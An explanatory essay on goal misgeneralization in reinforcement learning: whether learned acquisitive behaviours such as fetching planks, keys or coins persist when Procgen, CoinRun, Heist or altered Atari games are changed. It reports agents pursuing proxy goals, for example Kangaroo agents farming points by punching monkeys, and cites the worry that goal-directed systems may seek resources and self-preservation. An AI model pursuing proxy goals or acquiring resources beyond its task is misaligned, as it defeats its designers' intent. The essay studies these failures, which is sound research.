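# Do acquisitive behaviors learned by reinforcement-learning agents survive changes to their environment?

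## What it means for a learned behavior to survive a change of environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers often study it in small simulated worlds such as mazes, grids and simple video games. In several of these worlds, programs have learned to collect, hold or shut away objects although nobody rewarded them for possession itself. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that keeps gathering keys it has no use for.

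Acquisitive behavior means gathering resources or objects, holding them, or denying them to others. The term describes what an agent does and leaves open whether anything inside the agent resembles a desire. If an agent in a toy world collects more than it needs, researchers can test whether this is more than a quirk of that world by changing the world and observing the agent again. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that learned policies often do badly in even slightly altered versions of the environment they trained in. There is more than one way to run such a test, and a behavior can disappear for opposite reasons.

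### A maze with a ditch in it

Suppose a mouse is in a small maze where a ditch cuts across the only path to a piece of cheese. There is a plank in a side passage. The mouse picks up the plank by stepping on its square, and one plank is enough to cross the ditch. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run, and no reward for anything else.

The mouse is the *agent*, and the maze with everything in it is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation (say, a picture of the maze from above) and takes an action (one square up, down, left or right). The environment then returns the next observation. The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. The aim is to choose the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In deep reinforcement learning the policy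 is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers so that actions that tend to lead to reward become more likely.

One run through the maze is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.95. If the mouse needs sixteen moves to fetch the plank and reach the cheese, its return is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If it could skip the side passage and arrive in ten moves, its return would be 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The reward for the cheese is the same whenever the mouse gets there, but arriving later lowers the return. One can read the 5 percent discount as a 5 percent chance, at every step, that the episode stops before the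 next reward arrives.

A *level* is one maze, with its own walls, objects and starting positions. Researchers usually create levels by *procedural generation* rather than by hand. An algorithm builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can train the agent on some seeds and hold out others. Training on levels sampled from a fixed random distribution is called *domain randomization*.

A "new" maze can be one generated from a fresh seed by the same generator, with the walls in new places but still one ditch and one plank, or one from an altered generator, which might have no ditch, five planks or a rival mouse. Deliberately altering the generator is an *environment perturbation*, and it may change the layout, appearance, object counts, rules, location of the reward or other players.

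### Rewarded, instrumental and surplus acquisition

Suppose the trained mouse fetches the plank in every maze. If the designer gives it a reward of 0.1 for each plank it picks up, plank-fetching is *rewarded* acquisition, and seeing it again in a thousand other mazes shows only that the mouse does what earns it reward. In the maze described above, the designer gives no reward for planks, and the mouse needs one only because of the ditch. Fetching the plank there is *instrumental* acquisition, meaning it is useful only as a step toward what the designer rewards.

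*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to define the instrumental case precisely. Informally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, a robot that fetches coffee acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If the result of any one of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could drop that step from its plan. Similarly, if a plank already lay across the ditch in the maze when the episode started, a mouse that wanted planks only for crossing would have no reason to enter the side passage.

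Acquisition is *surplus* when it continues after it has stopped being useful, as when a mouse goes down a side passage it doesn't need or picks up four planks for one ditch. "Surplus" describes how the behavior fits the current level, whereas "rewarded" and "instrumental" describe why training favored it. The same habit can therefore be instrumental in one maze and surplus in another.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can leave such a wasteful habit in place. They use the idea of a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behavior as the rewarded goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. For example, the proxy could be "reach the cheese having picked up every plank in the maze." With one ditch and one plank, the best route under this goal is also the best route under the true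 goal of reaching the cheese, so no amount of training on such levels favors one goal over the other. The bridged maze is a *distinguishing level*, where pursuing the proxy lowers the mouse's reward under the true goal, by about 0.17 with the numbers above.

Suppose one training level in a hundred is bridged. Averaged over all of training, the plank-collecting mouse then loses less than 0.002 of return, which an imperfect learning process can easily fail to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal wherever the goals conflict. Training can therefore produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on which rules a network learns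 most readily, which the theorem does not cover.

### Testing the old agent and training new ones

In a *frozen-policy test*, researchers stop a trained agent's learning and run it in an environment it did not train in. Kirk and colleagues call this "zero-shot", and their definition forbids any further training on the test levels or any data from them. In a *retraining test*, researchers change the environment, train new agents in it, and see whether the same behavior appears. Writers on the subject often conflate the two, calling a behavior "robust" or "fragile" without saying whether the old agent kept it or new agents rediscovered it.

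*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the difference between a change made during learning and one made afterwards. A mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse learns to head right. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times out of ten while the mouse is still learning from repeated trials, it learns to head left. If the odds change only for a single episode after the mouse has finished learning, it has no way of knowing and still heads right.

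Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They conclude that the training process is generally an agent in this sense, but the trained policy it produces is not, because the policy is frozen. They compare the policy to a thermostat, which would keep following the same rule if the heater were rewired to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

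Freezing a policy stops new learning but leaves in place whatever flexibility the agent already learned. The policy still maps observations to actions, so a mouse that can see the bridge may well respond to it. Kirk and colleagues add that a policy with access to the history of the episode can adapt within that episode.

The frozen-policy test bears on whether what one agent learned in training still leads it to fetch planks in worlds unlike those it trained in. The retraining test bears on a broader hypothesis, that fetching things increases reward across a range of environments and that training tends to produce agents that do it. This second hypothesis is closer to a long-standing worry in AI safety, which Kenton and colleagues trace to a 2008 paper by Omohundro, that competent goal-directed systems may pursue resources and self-preservation as means to other ends. One trained agent's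 failure in a changed environment is very weak evidence against it.

A behavior can pass either test and fail the other. If the planks are painted blue, the old mouse may no longer recognize them, while new mice trained with blue planks from the start learn to fetch them just as the old one did. If the generator no longer makes ditches, the old mouse may go on collecting planks out of what we would call habit in an animal, while new mice, which never had a use for planks, walk past them.

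Retraining also has a weakness. New mice trained where planks are useless will mostly ignore them, which is expected because training discourages wasted steps. Retraining is informative when acquisition is possible, is not itself rewarded, and is only one of several ways to reach the reward. An intermediate method is to let the old agent keep learning in the changed environment. This is useful for measuring how fast a habit fades or adapts, but it doesn't separate what the agent learned before the change from what it learned afterward.

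### Breakdown, persistence and adjustment

Suppose we bridge the ditch, leave the loose plank where it was, and let the frozen mouse run again. Broadly, one of three things happens. The mouse may wander about and get stuck against a wall, fetch the plank and reach the cheese on the sixteenth move as it always did, or cross the bridge and reach the cheese on the tenth.

Getting stuck is a *capability failure*, or brittleness in the ordinary sense, because the agent no longer acts competently in the changed environment. The mouse has stopped fetching planks, but it has also lost everything else it could do, so we learn almost nothing from this about why it fetched them.

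The mouse that still fetches the plank fails differently. It navigates and handles planks well but uses them for the wrong purpose. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in the changed environment but pursues a proxy goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. Their definition requires only that the behavior can be viewed as performing some other task well, and the agent need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

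Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing competent behavior from mere motion by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it is running a fixed program with no goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, and the agent earns little reward in the changed environment, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They concede that the calculation needs a prior over possible goals, which is hard to choose, and that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

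Surplus acquisition will often be a mild case, near the edge of what the definition counts as "low." The plank-collecting mouse, for example, still eats the cheese, but six moves late. A common measure, the *generalization gap*, misses this loss completely. It is the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen levels. In training, with the ditch open, the mouse earned 0.46. With the ditch bridged, it takes the same sixteen moves and earns 0.46 again, so the gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random is also likely to have a gap of zero. *Regret*, the shortfall from the best return possible in that level, does register the waste, at 0.63 minus 0.46. But regret shows only that the agent lost something, so someone has to watch what the agent did to learn that collecting planks caused the loss.

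The mouse that crosses the bridge has stopped fetching planks because it has adjusted to what now earns reward. By the reasoning of Ward and colleagues, its behavior is the best evidence of the three that the mouse fetched planks *in order to* cross, although a tally of whether the behavior persisted would group it with the mouse stuck against the wall. Their definition of intention has a purely behavioral version that doesn't require access to the agent's goals: if fixing an outcome makes the agent change its behavior, the agent intended that outcome. An agent that stops acquiring when acquisition stops helping therefore seems to have been acquiring as a means to an end.

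How much we can conclude from this test depends on the agent. Ward and colleagues show that the behavioral definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only for a strict gain in utility. Few trained networks come close to meeting these conditions. The mouse might have learned only the rule "if there is an open ditch in view, go to the plank," which passes the bridge test but fails when the ditch is around a corner. Testing several changes to the environment therefore gives better evidence than testing one. If the mouse fetches planks as a means of crossing ditches, it should take two when there are two ditches to cross and none when the ditch is too wide for a plank to span. If it also takes two when there is one ditch and a spare plank on the floor, that is evidence against the instrumental interpretation.

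## Procgen: how many levels an agent must see before it handles new ones

We can learn from bridging the ditch why the mouse fetches planks, but only if the mouse can find its way around an unfamiliar maze. Most researchers who measure how much variety an agent needs in training to handle new levels use Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the games and reported the first large experiments on them.

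### Sixteen games and two measures

In Maze, one of the games, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In CoinRun the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin. In Miner it digs for diamonds under falling boulders. In Heist it must steal a gem behind colored locks, using keys scattered around a maze. In all sixteen games the agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. Procedural generation sets the layout, the backgrounds, and where and when objects appear.

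Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy in small steps toward actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent trained on a fixed set of levels, with one drawn at random for each episode. The researchers then tested the agent on levels from the generator's full range. This is the mildest kind of frozen-policy test, because the new levels come from the same generator and follow the same rules.

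The first measure is the generalization gap, the drop in average return from training levels to unseen ones. The second puts games with different scoring on one scale. If R is an agent's average return in a game, its *normalized return* is

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained with its view of the game blanked out. R_max is the highest achievable score or, in two games where that is hard to work out, the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps. In Heist at the hard setting, R_min is 2 and R_max is 10, so an average return of 6 gives an R_norm of 0.5. Averaging R_norm over the sixteen games gives one score for the whole benchmark.

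The two measures can conflict. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in some games the gap is small only because the agents also play badly on the training levels.

### Up to ten thousand levels

Until about 2018, most researchers tested agents on the same levels used in training. That hides *overfitting*, in which an agent does well in training by relying on details that don't carry over to new levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, later the first of the Procgen games, to expose this problem. They credit Zhang and colleagues (2018) with showing, in generated grid mazes, that agents have a large capacity to memorize particular levels. Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual ways of adding randomness, such as occasionally repeating the agent's last action or varying how an episode starts, often fail to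 prevent this memorization.

The CoinRun experiment used nine training sets. Eight held between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unlimited, so the agent met a new level in nearly every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent with 100 levels attempted each at least 2,500 times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and some even at 16,000. Agents trained on unlimited levels did best on new ones.

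The Procgen experiment repeated this in all sixteen games, with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. In almost every game, Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small sets, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Any claim that a learned behavior is brittle should account for this, because we should expect an agent trained on a few hundred levels to do worse in new ones whether or not anyone has changed the rules.

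In many of the games, beyond a certain number of levels, agents scored higher on their training levels as the training set grew. Usually in machine learning a larger training set is harder to fit, so training scores fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an accidental curriculum, since generated levels vary widely in difficulty and an agent can learn a skill on an easy level that helps it on a hard one. They support this with an experiment in which they trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games. An agent acting at random on such a level is extremely unlikely to find any reward, so it has nothing to learn from, and PPO's average return was zero after 200 million steps. Varied levels therefore help agents learn the task as well as transfer it to new levels.

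How brittle an agent looks also depends partly on the size of its neural network. Cobbe and colleagues compared a small network of an older design, often used for Atari games, with a deeper design at three widths. The widest version had about sixteen times as many adjustable numbers as the narrowest. Larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels, while the small older one almost completely failed to train. Larger networks had also done better in the CoinRun experiments, although with diminishing returns once the network was large enough.

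### The same levels in the same order

In classic Atari benchmarks, an agent faces nearly the same sequence of situations every time it plays. To see what such training teaches, Cobbe and colleagues removed the randomness from Procgen. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through later levels in a fixed order by completing each one. Failing a level ended the episode. The sequence had no final level, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game.

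The agents scored well in training. In most of the games, they became competent on the first several levels and kept getting further. When Cobbe and colleagues kept the same agents and rules but drew the sequence of levels at random, the scores collapsed. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general, and they describe "an illusion of meaningful progress."

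The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a fixed level order from that of a tiny training set. An agent that rarely gets past level twenty has seen only about twenty levels, and the early ones far more often than the rest. The other results suggest that such a small set would have been enough to produce this result. Either way, skillful play on the training levels is poor evidence that an agent has learned the skill it seems to display. An agent that reliably picks up a key in a fixed sequence of levels may have learned only which buttons to press at that moment.

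### Why memorizing pays

In a hypothetical example, the mouse starts at a fork, with cheese ten moves away at the end of either the left or the right arm. It trains on two mazes, one with blue walls and cheese on the left, the other with red walls and cheese on the right. The mouse could learn to go left when the walls are blue and right when they are red. Or it could learn to search, trying the left arm first and then the right one if it reaches a dead end.

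With a discount factor of 0.95, the color rule earns 0.95⁹, or 0.63, in both mazes. Searching also earns 0.63 in the blue maze, but in the red one it takes thirty moves and earns 0.95²⁹, or 0.23, so its average is 0.43. Training therefore favors the color rule, and no policy can do better on these two mazes.

In a maze with green walls, where color doesn't predict the cheese's location, the mouse still follows its rule down one of the arms. If that arm is the wrong one, the mouse stays at the dead end because nothing in view makes it turn back. It gets the cheese half the time and earns 0.32 on average, while a mouse that searches still earns 0.43. To beat searching, the mouse would have to choose the correct arm in about 68 percent of new mazes. If wall color did predict the cheese's location, a mouse might learn to do that after thousands of mazes, but it can't learn it from two.

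Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) generalize this argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or use a hand-drawn map, which works whenever it reads the map correctly. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. In new zoos, the map is better only if the robot reads more than 95 percent of unfamiliar maps correctly.

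To put this in symbols, let D be everything the agent experienced in training. Many versions M of the full game could have produced D, differing in what happens on levels the agent hasn't seen, and P(M | D) is how probable each version is, given D. If J_M(π) is the return of policy π in version M, then its expected return at test time is the average

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

summed over all versions M. The agent is in the position of someone for whom a stranger has picked one version at random without revealing which. Mathematicians call a decision problem with hidden facts a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an *epistemic* POMDP, because what hides the facts is the agent's limited experience. The picture on the screen may contain everything needed to solve the level, as the zoo map does, and the agent still can't use it. The equation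 holds exactly only if the starting assumptions about which games are likely were correct, which nobody can guarantee for a real network.

Standard training ignores this uncertainty and looks for the best policy on the levels at hand. Ghosh and colleagues prove, using only two environments, that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point per step in 99 percent of the possible worlds and loses 100 points per step in the rest. Always pressing is the best policy in most worlds, but its average across all of them is 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01 points per step. An agent that presses at random half the time loses only half as much.

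An agent that accounts for its own uncertainty will usually use memory, so that when one guess fails it tries another. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues turned an image-labeling task into a game in which the agent guesses what an image shows until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Ordinary training produced an agent that kept repeating the same wrong label. A variant that ruled out labels it had already tried did no better on the training images but much better on new ones.

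An agent without memory can get some of the same benefit by acting partly at random, since it then won't stand at a dead end forever. This fits an earlier result from CoinRun, where Cobbe and colleagues used sets of 500 levels and found that making the agent's actions partly random improved scores on new levels more than any of the four standard techniques against overfitting they had tried. But randomness in the wrong place does harm. Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, and the cheese is at the end of either the all-left path or the all-right path. A mouse that flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps to that side finds the cheese on half its attempts, while one that flips a coin at every fork finds it on one attempt in 1,024.

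On Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalized them for disagreeing. The combined agent beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended below the random policy it had started from, while the combined agent avoided this decline. Four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of the benefit may come from using several networks, and the theory probably accounts for only some of the improvement.

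### Overfitting to the generator

Even ten thousand levels have a good deal in common if they come from one generator. To test agents on levels from a different source, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four arcade games, trained agents on the generated levels, and then tested them on five human-designed levels per game.

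In the first and simplest experiment, agents trained on a single hand-designed level of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to grab a key and leave through a door without being killed. The agents averaged 6.97 out of 8 on that level. They averaged between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four hand-designed levels, and an agent pressing buttons at random did better on three of those.

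Training on generated levels helped, but how much of the improvement carried over to human-designed levels depended on the game. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the best agents won 57 percent of unseen generated levels at the hardest setting but none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, agents scored about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Results in Boulderdash fell between these two. Justesen and colleagues conclude that agents can overfit to a generator just as they overfit to a level, and that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on how the generator works.

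The Frogs result shows that a good Procgen score is not necessarily a sign of general robustness. Agents had closed much of the gap on unseen generated levels, but the researchers could not predict from this how they would do on levels a person had drawn. Any change to the environment that the generator cannot produce, such as a bridge over the ditch when no training maze had one, is more like the hand-designed levels than like Procgen's test set.

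Researchers have since generated much richer worlds. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on generating machine-learning problems automatically, lists XLand, a set of three-dimensional worlds that Stooke and colleagues built in 2021, alongside grid worlds, physics simulators and games. A good score on held-out levels is more impressive when the generator is broader, because those levels can differ from the training ones in more ways. But the limit that Justesen and colleagues found remains, because the held-out levels still come from the same generator.

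### Where the gap stands in 2026

Researchers still mostly use the lower-compute version of the benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues recommended, with 200 training levels at the easy setting. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows it as the standard protocol. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) does too, and reports a significant improvement on Procgen tasks from a network that learns to ignore irrelevant relations between objects.

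In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised the mean normalized return on test levels across the whole suite from 0.42 to 0.64, which they describe as matching or exceeding the best methods of the time. They gave the agent its last sixteen frames instead of one, changed the network so that it could detect patterns across time, and doubled its width. They also report that an "optimality gap" shrank from 0.58 to 0.36, but this is the distance from a top score of 1, not the difference between training and test levels.

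Jesson and Jiang got this result with a training method that puts more weight on exploration. When they gave PPO the longer view and the new network, without the extra width, it didn't improve in the same way and got worse in some games, so a larger network doesn't always bring the benefit that Cobbe and colleagues saw. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little fresh experience to make use of a larger network.

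In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, a small budget, and compared their scores on unseen levels with those of an agent pressing buttons at random. Keshari also compared two ways of choosing actions from a trained policy, which assigns a probability to each action. One draws an action according to these probabilities, and the other always takes the most probable action. The first two score columns below are for random play and drawn actions, and the gap is also for drawn actions.

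| Game | Random play, unseen levels | Drawn actions, unseen levels | Most probable action, unseen levels | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but on new levels the Miner agents scored about five times as much as random play, while the Heist agents did no better than random. CoinRun has almost no gap, but its agents were far from mastering the game.

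In Miner, the agents did well when their actions were drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, but the same networks scored below random play in all six training runs when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an unsure agent that always takes the action it slightly prefers can repeat a failing move forever, like the mouse at the dead end, where a random player would eventually get away. The experiments don't isolate the cause. A report that a behavior "vanished" when researchers froze the policy should therefore state how they chose its actions.

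Heist is the game most relevant here because it gives a reward of 10 for the gem and nothing for the keys, which makes gathering keys instrumental. Keshari trained some Heist agents for longer, 25 million steps, and their average return rose to 6.94 on training levels. On new levels it was 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. These returns correspond to stealing the gem in about 69 percent of training levels and 30 percent of new ones, compared with 32 percent for random play. On Cobbe and colleagues' normalized scale for the easy setting, the agents scored 0.53 on training levels and −0.08 on new ones.

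These results come from one independent researcher with modest computing power, and Keshari acknowledges that the 8-million-step agents fall short of what standard training achieves. The longer runs also differed from the shorter ones in how many copies of the game ran in parallel, not just in the number of steps. But Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' curve for Heist on unseen easy levels also ends close to random play. Ghosh and colleagues did better than PPO in this game with the same number of levels, so some methods may still generalize from 200 levels. With ordinary PPO and a few hundred levels, though, an agent's key-gathering seems to give it no measurable advantage on levels it hasn't seen.

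### What a score leaves out

The scores don't establish that the Heist agents stop gathering keys on new levels. An agent that collects every key and then gets lost on the way to the gem earns zero, as does an agent that walks into a wall from the start, even though only the first agent's key-gathering has survived the change of level.

The scores also don't show whether an agent collects more than it needs. Procgen's reported returns don't discount later rewards, so an agent that picks up an unneeded key before stealing the gem gets the same 10 points as one that goes straight to the gem. Training uses a discount factor of 0.999, so a needless detour of fifty steps reduces the discounted reward by about 5 percent. This discourages waste somewhat, but the reported score doesn't include the reduction. In games that do reward gathering, such as Miner, a low score doesn't show whether the agent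 ignored the diamonds or a boulder fell on it on the way to them.

Finding out which behavior changed requires watching the agent play. Justesen and colleagues watched their Zelda agents and saw that the best of them reliably avoided or killed enemies, but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. They couldn't tell whether the mazes were too hard to navigate or the agents lacked "motivation towards the key and door." Watching more episodes of the same kind wouldn't help, since an agent would often fail to reach the key under either explanation. Distinguishing between them requires a level where an agent that can't reach an object behaves differently from one that is heading for something else, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved away from the right-hand end.

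## Pong, CoinRun and Maze: agents that follow a cue instead of the goal

In the video game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. An agent can learn to win easily while watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the standard game, that paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so the agent's score doesn't show which of the two it is watching. Researchers had to alter the game to find out.

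### Editing a game while it runs

Pong is one of the Atari games that make up the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning. These games have no generator for new levels, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altered versions, using a tool from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024).

HackAtari changes Atari games by overwriting their working memory as they run, because their source code is proprietary. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns the cars black. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 50 does nothing, because the game overwrites it a moment later, but changing cell 21 moves the paddle. The researchers used this to build a version of Pong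 with a "lazy" opponent. Whenever the ball is heading toward the agent, the tool keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball.

Most earlier tests of this kind made the games harder, so a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty, and a person might do worse too. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that leave a game as easy as before or make it easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway. An agent that has learned to cross roads should have no trouble with stopped cars. If its score falls anyway, it was probably relying on something other than the skill it seemed to have.

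### The wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered the Pong problem using SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them such as distances and speeds, and picks its move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

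This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the two heights have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. Ordinary deep networks had learned the same strategy. Such networks are usually inspected with a heat map of the parts of the image that influence their decisions. The heat maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

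The researchers then removed the opponent from the objects a SCoBot could use. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so an agent can win at Pong by watching the ball. Ordinary training had given agents no reason to rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle.

The invisible opponent is a slightly unfair test, because a screen with one paddle missing looks unlike anything the agent saw in training. The lazy opponent is fairer, because both paddles stay visible and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues ran this test on frozen agents from the original game and on new agents trained on the altered one. The table gives average scores for PPO agents and for a few human players, who practiced only on the original games.

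| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | New agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
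| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. The frozen agent went from winning by 16 points to losing by almost 13, while new agents trained against the lazy opponent won by 18. The altered game can therefore be learned, and the old agent failed because of what it had learned before. Random play loses by about 20 points, so the agent kept a little of its skill. It was about as bad as the human players, who played poorly both before and after the change.

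Boxing doesn't fit the argument about easier games, since people also did worse with one arm. Kangaroo is an exception for a different reason. The mother kangaroo in this game is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues point out that an agent can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Without monkeys, an agent that learned to punch them loses its source of points, and newly trained agents never got far enough to find any other reward. The frozen agent had learned what the game's designers rewarded, so its score of zero doesn't show that it misread a cue.

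### Thirty-two altered games and 128 people

Blüml and colleagues repeated the frozen-policy test on a larger scale, with 17 games and one to four changes to each. They put the total at 30 in one place, but their full list of results has 32. They tested PPO and several other standard methods, along with "object-centric" agents, which use information about separate objects rather than the raw image alone. The agents trained for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as in the earlier HackAtari experiments. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and an expert human gets 1, and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers.

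Every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered games. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 percent. Agents trained with the IMPALA method, whose networks were more elaborate than those of the other standard agents, still averaged above the expert human level on the altered games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the learning algorithm for adapting to such changes. Part of the SCoBots' advantage may come from not having to recognize objects, since in the original SCoBots experiments a nearly perfect tool read the objects' positions from the game's memory.

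IMPALA's result is a reason not to take the paper's title too literally. An agent can lose much of its score to a harmless change and still play better than most people. An agent with a high average could still fail completely in a particular game.

To check that the changes were harmless, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online, aged 18 to 73, and assigned each person one of 15 games. The participants practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. They maintained their scores in many of the altered games and adapted far better than the agents.

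The comparison favors people. The researchers chose altered games in which most agents had done worse, and the participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. People also start with a lifetime's experience of balls and roads. The study is good evidence that the altered games are no harder for a player who can adapt, but it is a poor measure of how far agents are behind people.

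### A coin in a new place

In Pong, an agent that misjudges where the ball will arrive loses the point, whatever else it can do. Langosco and colleagues changed CoinRun in a way that left the agent's skills intact. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. In training, reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had found necessary to close the generalization gap in Procgen.

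The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This agent had learned to run to the right, which looked like collecting coins during training. Running to the right survived a change in the environment even though coin-collecting didn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the learned behavior was brittle. The same could be true of agents that seem to gather food or keys. Before asking whether an acquisitive behavior survives, we need some evidence that the agent learned to acquire things.

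The Pong and CoinRun agents both relied on a cue that had always agreed with the goal in training, but they used it for different things. The Pong agent used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was, so every shot depended on the cue. The CoinRun agent used its cue only to decide where to go. It jumped and dodged in response to the saws and enemies in front of it, which were still where they appeared to be.

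The two cases aren't completely distinct. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe the Pong failure as "goal misalignment," and we could say that their agent competently pursues the goal of staying level with the other paddle. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would count as goal misgeneralization if the agent does keep level with a paddle that has stopped moving. We can't tell from the scores whether it does, because they show only that the agent stopped returning the ball.

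### Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels

The coin was always at the right-hand end of the CoinRun agent's training levels, so training on more levels like these wouldn't have helped. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

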